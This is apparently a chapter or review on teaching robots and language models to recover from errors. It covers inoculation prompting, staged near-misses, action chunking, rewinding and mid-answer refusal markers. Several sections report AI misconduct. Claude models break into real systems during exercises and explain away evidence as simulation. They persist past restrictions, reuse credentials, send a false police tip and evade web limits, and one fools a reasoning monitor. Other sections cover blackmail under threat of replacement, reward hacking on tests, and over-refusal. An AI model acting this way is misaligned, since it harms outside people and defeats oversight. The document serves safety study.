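Masking works only if the good and bad parts are in different steps, but sometimes they are in the same words. For example, a neatly written program can also cheat on its tests, and an engineer may want a model to learn the neatness without the cheating.

Inoculation prompting deals with this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaving that instruction out when people use the model. In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English without that instruction but still often used capitals.

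Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. With log-loss, the signal that raises the word's score is 1 − p, so the instruction reduces that signal from 0.99 to 0.1. The capitals are still surprising, so the model still has to learn them.

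The same approach worked on emergent misalignment. One sentence telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by training on the insecure code, the reward hacking and the odd tastes, while the model still learned each narrow behaviour. An instruction that mentioned writing code, but not any flaw in it, did not help.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that all cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, probably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

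The method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, one instruction told the model to act as though the user's answer was right. Changing the first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest first testing which instructions most strongly bring out the bad behaviour in the untrained model. In four of their five cases, this test predicted fairly well which instructions would work. In the fifth, it could not predict this because no instruction brought out any cheating.

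The bad behaviour can also come back. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about the security of the model's code could still trigger broad misbehaviour in a model trained with inoculation prompts. They studied only training on fixed examples, but they cite other work in which similar prompts reduced cheating in reinforcement learning.

Inoculation poses an extra problem with recovery data, because an instruction such as "make a mistake and then fix it" describes the recovery as well as the mistake. It might therefore make the model less likely to recover when the instruction is absent. In the Spanish experiment, inoculating against Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's use of capitals. Masking is therefore the better first choice when someone can mark where the mistake ends, and inoculation is more useful when the mistake and the useful behaviour can't be separated. The robot-training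 method Recap uses an idea similar to inoculation. It labels each action as better or worse than expected, so the policy can associate poor actions with the label instead of learning them as normal behaviour.

### Recovering only when the danger looks staged

Staged dangers often share an incidental feature. For example, an operator might always put the misplaced cube in the same corner of the table, or the harmful answers in training examples might always break off mid-sentence. A learner can come to rely on that feature, as ALVINN relied on the smears in its edited images, and then fail to recover from a real danger that lacks it.

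Language models may also be able to tell that a whole situation is a test. The Jerusalem Post describes 2025 evaluations in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a simulated company when it faced replacement. The models in that research behaved more dangerously when they concluded the situation was real.

An accident produced more detailed measurements. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

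Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly described new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. The 79% doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that called everything real would score 100%. But the gap suggests that the model could recognise signs that a system was real, and that the earlier part of the run affected how it interpreted them.

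Changing the model's beliefs didn't necessarily change its actions. Anthropic reran the exercise from just before the model decided to upload a malicious software package, and added stronger evidence to the preceding text that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. When the text explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of these runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

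Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in a simulated copy of the exercise, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. In the 2025 evaluations, by contrast, models behaved worse when they believed the situation was real. Engineers therefore can't assume that a staged test will always make a model look safer or always more dangerous.

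None of these experiments tested a model that had trained on staged recoveries. The possibility that such a model would recover only when a danger looked artificial is still conjecture, but it is fairly easy to test. Engineers can vary the danger and the signs of staging separately and count how often the learner begins a recovery. These figures are invented:

| | Signs of staging present | Signs of staging absent |
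|---|---|---|
| Danger | 95% | 40% |
| No danger | 30% | 2% |

The learner misses most of the dangers that look real, and in safe situations it often reacts to the signs alone. If it responded only to danger, the figures in both columns would be nearly the same. Testing it only on newly staged dangers would give 95% and would not reveal the problem.

The main difficulty is finding dangers that show no signs of staging. Recordings of near-misses from ordinary use are the best source but are rare. Developers can also edit the evidence, as Anthropic did, but the edits can leave their own signs. Wichers and colleagues avoided the problem in a simpler setting by reversing the misleading sign. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was favourable, then tested it on reviews where that connection was reversed. A model that relied on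 mentions of ambience would get those ratings wrong.

Asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test is less reliable than watching what it does. When Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 run at various points and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when the model was assured that its answer would stay private.

A practical remedy is to include the same signs in uneventful examples. If the operator also places the cube by hand before ordinary demonstrations, and sometimes uses that corner when nothing is wrong, the placement no longer predicts danger. Staging failures in several unrelated ways should also help, especially if engineers reserve one of them for testing.

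### Recovering when nothing is wrong

Researchers have already observed needless recovery. In the EgoRecovery experiment, the robot succeeded less often from ordinary starting positions when its recovery behaviour was always on. Language models that had learned to discard bad answers also discarded some safe ones.

Needless recoveries can make up a much larger share of all recoveries in use than in training, because danger is much rarer. Suppose a learner starts a recovery in 99% of dangerous situations and 1% of safe ones. If half of the training examples are dangerous, 99% of its recoveries in training are justified. If only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous in ordinary use, 100,000 situations include 100 dangerous ones, and the learner starts 99 justified recoveries and 999 needless ones, so only about 9% are justified. Engineers therefore need to test over long stretches of ordinary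 operation and count needless recoveries as well as missed dangers.

Excessive caution has also been observed, at least in language models, which can refuse many more harmless questions after safety training. The most promising remedy so far is to stage needless refusals as well as harmful answers, as Peng and colleagues did.

A robot could become too cautious in a similar way, although this is a prediction from the formula in Recovery RL, not a reported result. With a discount factor of 0.9, lowering the risk threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the recovery policy take control 21 steps, rather than six, before an inevitable collision. A robot working in a narrow space might then spend most of its time backing away.

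A more worrying possibility is that a learner will enter risky situations because rescue has always followed. This is also conjecture, and it depends on the training method. A learner that maximises reward might have a reason to seek trouble, but one that only copies masked recoveries has no obvious reason to, since it gets no reward for getting into trouble.

Suppose a careful route always earns 0.9 points. A shortcut earns 1 point when it goes well, but leads to trouble 20% of the time. In training, somebody always rescues the learner, which then finishes with 0.8 points. The shortcut earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 points on average, so the learner should prefer it. If rescue works only half the time in real use, and a failed rescue scores −5 points, the shortcut's average falls to 0.38.

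Data that leave out failed recoveries encourage this error. In the T-shirt dataset of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every episode ended in success, so the only penalty for a miss was the extra steps. That scoring is reasonable for T-shirts but would be dangerous for a car.

One remedy is to penalize the learner for each rescue. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 points would lower the shortcut's average score in training to 0.86, below the careful route's. Engineers can also keep failed recoveries in the data used to estimate value, even if they leave them out of the data the learner imitates.

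Recovery training may make a learner get into trouble more often, and the final success rate can hide this. To detect it, researchers would need to count how often the learner gets into trouble before and after training. For example, a learner that gets into trouble in 10% of runs and recovers half the time fails in 5% of runs. If after training it gets into trouble in 30% of runs and recovers 90% of the time, its failure rate falls to 3% even though it gets into trouble three times as often.

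Peng and colleagues' model became less safe when every harmful request in training came with flawed reasoning, probably because it had no practice at avoiding such reasoning rather than because it had learned to favor it. The remedy was to include examples that started without the flawed reasoning.

### Trying again when it should stop

A learner can also keep looking for a way forward when it should give up. Anthropic has observed this in Claude and calls it persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the term covers cases where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

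Mythos 5 was an extreme case. It needed an email address to create the account for uploading its package. It took more than 200 actions trying email providers and about 260 more looking for a phone number, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before it found a disposable email service that worked. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages, but the model used credentials from one of the computers to enter a live database.

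No evidence links this behaviour to recovery training. Anthropic examined its training data for the cause of the model's biased reasoning and found no single explanation. That recovery training could encourage persistence is still a reasonable concern, because many of the datasets contain only recoveries that end with a finished task. A policy trained on them gets many examples of trying again but none of stopping to ask for help.

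Reminders worked best when they were recent. When Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave other systems alone, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the message came right before its next action. If three of the model's own turns came between them, it stopped only 40% of the time. The model may have been following its own recent text, much as the models in Peng and colleagues' experiments continued from flawed reasoning.

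A sensible precaution is to stage some near-misses in which the only good ending is for the model to stop, undo what it can and report the problem. These should include long runs, where the model has already taken many steps in the wrong plan. Automatic filters that keep only completed tasks would discard these examples, so the examples need a separate measure of success.

### Exercises with real consequences

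Staging a near-miss is safe only if its effects stay within the exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude's actions affected real websites. These cases happened during evaluations or internal use, not recovery training, so they don't show whether such training works. They are relevant because people who stage near-misses also need to contain a model that may behave badly.

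On 18 July 2026, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about a case. According to Fortune, the site's records showed that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

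*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control had prevented further harm.

In other cases, Claude exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

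The break-ins show how hard it can be to find such incidents afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a group of records in which the company later found a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found no further cases of similar severity.

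Automated monitoring can fail too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was a simulation. Newer monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

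Recovery training needs strong containment because it deliberately puts the learner in a bad state and then lets it act. A half-finished harmful answer can't do much by itself if the model can only write text, but a robot or an agent that can send messages or run commands could do harm before it recovers. Engineers can block outside connections in the network itself, replace real forms with copies that send nothing, and check that the internet can't be reached from inside the exercise before they put a model there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further safeguard, a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. When it detects either, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

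Better containment can make staging easier for a model to recognise. A sealed copy of a website may have no recent news, other users or working links to the rest of the web. Adding realistic details to the copy is safer than connecting it to the real site. Telling the model that it is in a simulation does not replace a barrier, and may increase the harm if the barrier fails. Mythos 5's instructions told it that it was in a simulation, and it kept using that idea to explain away evidence that its actions were real.

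## Getting recovery without staging failures

Staging near-misses takes time, can teach the wrong lesson and may do damage, so it is worthwhile only if easier, safer methods are not enough. Engineers can get some of the same benefit by changing how a trained policy runs, or by using recordings that contain no planned recoveries.

### Looking less often

Action chunking is the easiest alternative because it needs no extra data. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, called a chunk, from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy gets a new observation. This helps prevent errors because a policy that reacts badly to small deviations does less harm if it reacts less often, though it also can't react to anything that happens between observations.

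Suppose a deviation x becomes 0.5x + u after one step, where u is the control, so the deviation halves at every step if the policy does nothing. The expert's recordings never leave x = 0, and the learner happens to have acquired the response u = 0.6x, which pushes the wrong way. If it observes the deviation at every step, the deviation grows by 10% each time. Now suppose it plans four actions at once, assuming the deviation will halve at each step. The plan is 0.6x, 0.3x, 0.15x and 0.075x. Carrying it out without new observations turns x into 1.1x, then 0.85x, 0.575x and 0.3625x. After 20 steps, a 1 cm deviation grows to 6.7 cm if the learner observes it at every step, and shrinks to less than 0.1 mm if the learner plans four actions at a time.

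Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem on noise injection needs disturbed recordings, also proved one on chunking that needs only ordinary ones. If the system is stable by itself and the chunks are long enough, then

J_run ≤ C · J_demo,

where J_run is again the learner's error over a whole rollout and J_demo its error on the demonstrations. C doesn't depend on the length of the task, so errors don't compound. Without chunking, they can grow exponentially even in a stable system.

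A system is "stable by itself" if, when two runs start in different states and receive the same actions, the distance between them after t steps is at most Kρᵗ times the starting distance, for some K and some ρ below 1. The effect of a wrong action must fade in the same way. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with K and with how sharply the policy responds, though it increases as ρ approaches 1. The theorem also assumes that each chunk contains the actions the policy would take in some imagined system that it keeps stable, as in the example, but this system need not resemble the real one.

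A robot arm can meet the stability condition if the policy chooses positions instead of motor forces, because a fast low-level controller then pulls the arm towards each position. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting long chunks but using only the first action helped much less. The success rate fell again when the robot carried out 32 actions, about a second and a half of movement, without new observations.

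Chunking ruined performance on Half-Cheetah, the simulated running body on which noise injection had worked well. Zhang and colleagues simply trained networks to output several actions and carried out the whole chunk. They attribute the poor performance to the body's instability, since no low-level controller steadies it, but they don't rule out that a more careful form of chunking could work. Small errors on an unstable body can grow quickly within a chunk. If a deviation grows by 20% a step, it more than quadruples in eight steps without a new observation.

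Even robot arms may not be as stable as the theorem requires. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action in each of many situations across twelve simulated tasks, replayed the remaining actions and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. Clearly unstable situations outnumbered clearly stable ones, which were rare. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, so in most situations the condition is neither confirmed nor refuted. Letting the policy observe again after the error seldom turned clear growth into clear shrinkage. Goyal recommends training policies explicitly on deviations.

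Another possible reason chunking works is that the later actions in a chunk are based on an earlier observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that this observation looks more like the training data because it comes from before the learner's errors had built up. On either explanation, chunking keeps a learner near the demonstrated path but does not help one that has already left it. Chunking can also cause failures. *REACT* (2026) describes a robot that kept pouring rice past the target mark because it was still carrying out a long chunk.

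### Returning to a checked position

A robot can also go back to a position from which its policy normally succeeds and try again. RaC's operators teach a policy to do this, but a separate program can do it for a policy trained without examples of recovery. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues built such a program for policies that plan several actions at a time (*Rewind-IL*, 2026).

The program detects trouble by comparing successive plans. At each step the policy makes a new plan that overlaps with the previous one, and the program averages the squared differences where they overlap. If the old plan for the next three movements was 2, 2 and 2 and the new one is 2, −1 and −1, the score is (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. In familiar situations the plans nearly agree, so a sudden rise suggests that something unexpected has happened. The alarm threshold is the score that only 0.1% of steps exceeded in ten successful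 rollouts, so nobody has to collect failures. On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the detector caught 92% of failed rollouts on average and raised no alarm in 98% of successful ones. It caught only half of the failures in towel folding, where successive plans disagree even when nothing is wrong.

A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, chooses the places to return to in advance. It marks moments in the demonstration videos when the robot has clearly finished part of the task, such as just after a grasp has closed. For each of these checkpoints, the program stores the policy's internal representation of the most typical example. During a rollout, it measures how closely the current situation resembles each one. When the resemblance has not improved for about a second, the program treats the checkpoint as passed and records the joint positions at the closest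 match. After an alarm, the robot moves straight back to those positions, discards its old plan and starts again. If somebody has reopened a drawer that the robot had closed, the scene resembles an earlier checkpoint, and the program can choose that one.

In the harder tests, an operator interfered with every rollout, for instance by nudging objects, until part of the task visibly failed. Each figure below is the average over 120 rollouts.

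| Recovery method | Success without interference | Success with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Another detector, same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Same detector, backing up only until the alarm stops | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The last row shows that where the robot returns to matters most. Backing up until the alarm stopped left the robot on the path that had led to the failure and hardly ever helped.

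These are large gains for a method without retraining, but the tests used interference that suited it. The policy can deal with a nudged object or a reopened drawer from an earlier position. Rewind-IL moves the arm back but does not restore the scene. If the robot has smashed a cup, rewinding to before the grasp puts the gripper above the pieces, and the policy will probably try to pick up a cup that no longer exists. Zheng and colleagues leave checking the scene before rewinding to future work. The same problem can arise when the change is harmless but lasting. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tests policies whose camera view changes partway through a movement. The policies coped better when the change came late, but returning the arm to its starting position removed that advantage.

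Rewinding can also interrupt rollouts that would have succeeded. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, express this as a simple balance. If a policy succeeds in a share S of rollouts and fails in a share F, and rewinding rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS.

On one set of simulated tasks, their best policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, so spoiling 1% of its successes would have outweighed rescuing every failure. Their own method retraces the arm's recent movements when a small added network predicts failure. On long tasks, where policies failed more often, it cut the failures of three policies by 19%, 30% and 48%. Unlike Rewind-IL's detector, the network needs examples of failure. For one policy, these came from 3,464 failed rollouts, which took only computing time in a simulator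 but would require a lot of clearing up on a real table.

### Joining up imperfect recordings

Recordings that engineers usually throw away may contain the movements needed for recovery. These include abandoned attempts, beginners' fumbles, and sessions in which operators push objects around to get used to the controls. A policy that copied them would learn to do the task badly, but parts of them may lead from an unusual situation to one that an expert's demonstration covers.

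Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called RISE that finds these parts. Like the method that Brandfonbrener and colleagues used on T-shirts, it estimates the value of each recorded action, but nobody has to record a failure and a recovery together. Every step in an expert recording earns a reward r of 1 and every other step earns 0. The program then fits

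Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′),

where s′ is the next state, V(s′) its value and γ a discount factor.

Suppose the expert always starts with a lampshade in the middle of the table, and states with the lampshade there are worth 10 points. One beginner pushed the lampshade from a corner to the edge, and another pushed it from the edge to the middle. If each push takes one step and γ = 0.9, the push from the edge is worth 9 points and the push from the corner is worth 8.1. A policy that picks the most valuable action will make both pushes in turn and then do what the expert did, although no recording shows the whole sequence. When the robot runs, one network proposes several actions like those in the recordings, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q.

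In practice, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so pieces of different recordings don't join exactly. The network that proposes actions also tends to propose only what someone did in a nearly identical state. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise networks whose output changes sharply between similar states, and copy actions from each recorded state to similar ones.

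The tests started the policies from a wider range of positions than the expert had covered. The first five rows below are for "play" data, in which people moved objects around without doing the task, and the last is for failed attempts.

| Task | Copying the expert only | Copying everything | Copying selected pieces | Offline learning without smoothing | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling two parts (simulated) | 14.7% | 2.0% | 43.3% | 16.3% | 70.7% |
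| The same, with a part tipped over | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 51.3% |
| Threading (simulated) | 17.3% | 0% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 22.7% |
| Placing a lampshade (real) | 17.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Folding cloth (real) | 0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Fitting a furniture leg (real) | 25.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

The tipped part is the most interesting case because the robot had to turn it over before it could do anything the expert had shown, and rewinding the arm would not have helped. The same play data also improved performance on two different tasks with the same object, so it takes less work per task than staging recoveries for each one.

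RISE helped much less with threading and cloth folding. Threading needs precision, and smoothing trades precision for a better chance of joining recordings, so engineers have to know where the task can tolerate less precision. Huang and colleagues also found cases where the imperfect and expert recordings still didn't overlap after smoothing, and they can't yet say in advance which data will help. A recovery can't come from recordings that never go near the failure. Someone who deliberately pushes objects into unusual places to broaden the play data is doing something close to staging, although nobody has to demonstrate the way back.

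### Leaving the learner to find its own way back

The learner can also supply the imperfect recordings. Huang and colleagues ran a weak policy, added its successes to the expert data and its failures to the imperfect data, and trained it again. Two rounds of this raised the success rate from 26.3% to 49.0% on the simulated assembly task and from 20% to 60% on the real lampshade task, without further human demonstrations.

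Full reinforcement learning goes further, because the learner tries actions that nobody has recorded. It practises on its own mistakes and can discover recoveries that no demonstrator knows. But it has to get into trouble, and fail to get out, many times before it learns. If a recovery takes five correct movements in a row and early exploration gets each one right a quarter of the time, only one attempt in 1,024 will succeed on average.

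When people stage a near-miss, they can choose how severe it is and stop in time. With trial and error, the danger arises during training, and nobody chooses how severe it is. Recovery RL reduces the number of accidents, but it first has to learn from some violations. A simulator removes the physical danger, but its hazards may not be accurate. Trial and error is much easier to justify for text. Peng and colleagues' models learned this way to override flawed reasoning, and a failed attempt produced only a bad answer that no user saw.

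### Reopening a language model's answer

Safety training mostly shapes a language model's opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy that uses this weakness. The conversation a chat model receives contains hidden markers, one of which opens the model's turn. Training has taught the model to refuse immediately after that marker, so a program can insert it again in the middle of an answer to prompt a refusal.

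At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the program makes a temporary copy of the answer so far, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program shows the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer. The model's parameters never change.

Given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused to continue less than 25% of the time. With the marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, also given 500 harmful tokens, refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. A version trained on Qi and colleagues' staged recovery examples refused 47% to 61% of the time, and the original model with the marker refused 79% to 94% of the time.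 The marker triggered refusals on 6.2% of harmless questions that sound harmful.

The method assumes that earlier training has taught the model to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. The marker can only bring that habit back, so it wouldn't help a model that has only learned to predict text. Zhang and colleagues found that the marker worked better the more thoroughly a model had learned to refuse, and that it did poorly on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. They could still detect the harm in that model with a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity at the marker. The classifier stopped nearly all harmful answers in every model they tried, up to 2,500 tokens in. But training it takes thousands of labelled conversations, and it needs access to the model's internals, which companies often don't give to outsiders.

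Retraining affected the classifier much less than it affected staged recoveries. Training on ordinary instructions for 50 steps cut the refusal rate of the recovery-trained Gemma from 90% to 10% when 100 harmful tokens came first. The classifier still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps. But anyone running their own copy of a model can switch the classifier off, so it is most useful to companies that run models on their own servers.

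Some harmful words may also reach the user before the next check. The only way to recover is to stop, which is right for a dangerous recipe but of little use to an agent that is halfway through moving a customer's files. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the marker just before an agent acts, but they have not tested this. At best, it would prevent the next bad action without repairing the last one.

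### Failures beyond their reach

Rewind-IL and the inserted marker both detect errors from the learner's own output, so they miss a learner that is consistently mistaken. *RESETTLE* (2026), which also uses disagreement among a policy's proposed actions to raise an alarm, shows seven failed rollouts that did not trigger one. In one rollout, a bowl was stuck against a drawer while the policy kept proposing much the same movement. A policy trained on recoveries from such a state needs no alarm, because it has learned how to respond to that state.

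Many failures also require the robot to put something right before it can try again. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a test of recovery in robots, separates failures that a simple retry can fix from harder ones in which the policy must first restore an object, the robot's posture or its surroundings. Retrying from a checkpoint doesn't teach that skill, and RISE can teach it only if somebody happened to record the movements. *Recova* (2026) trains separate skills for these repairs, such as setting a fallen object upright or pushing down a stuck ring, but its training data include failures staged in a simulated copy of the workstation.

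Staging near-misses can't make every failure recoverable either. *RoboRecover* (2026) counts a state as recoverable only if the original instruction still makes sense and some other policy could complete the task from there. By that definition, a smashed cup is unrecoverable no matter how a policy was trained.
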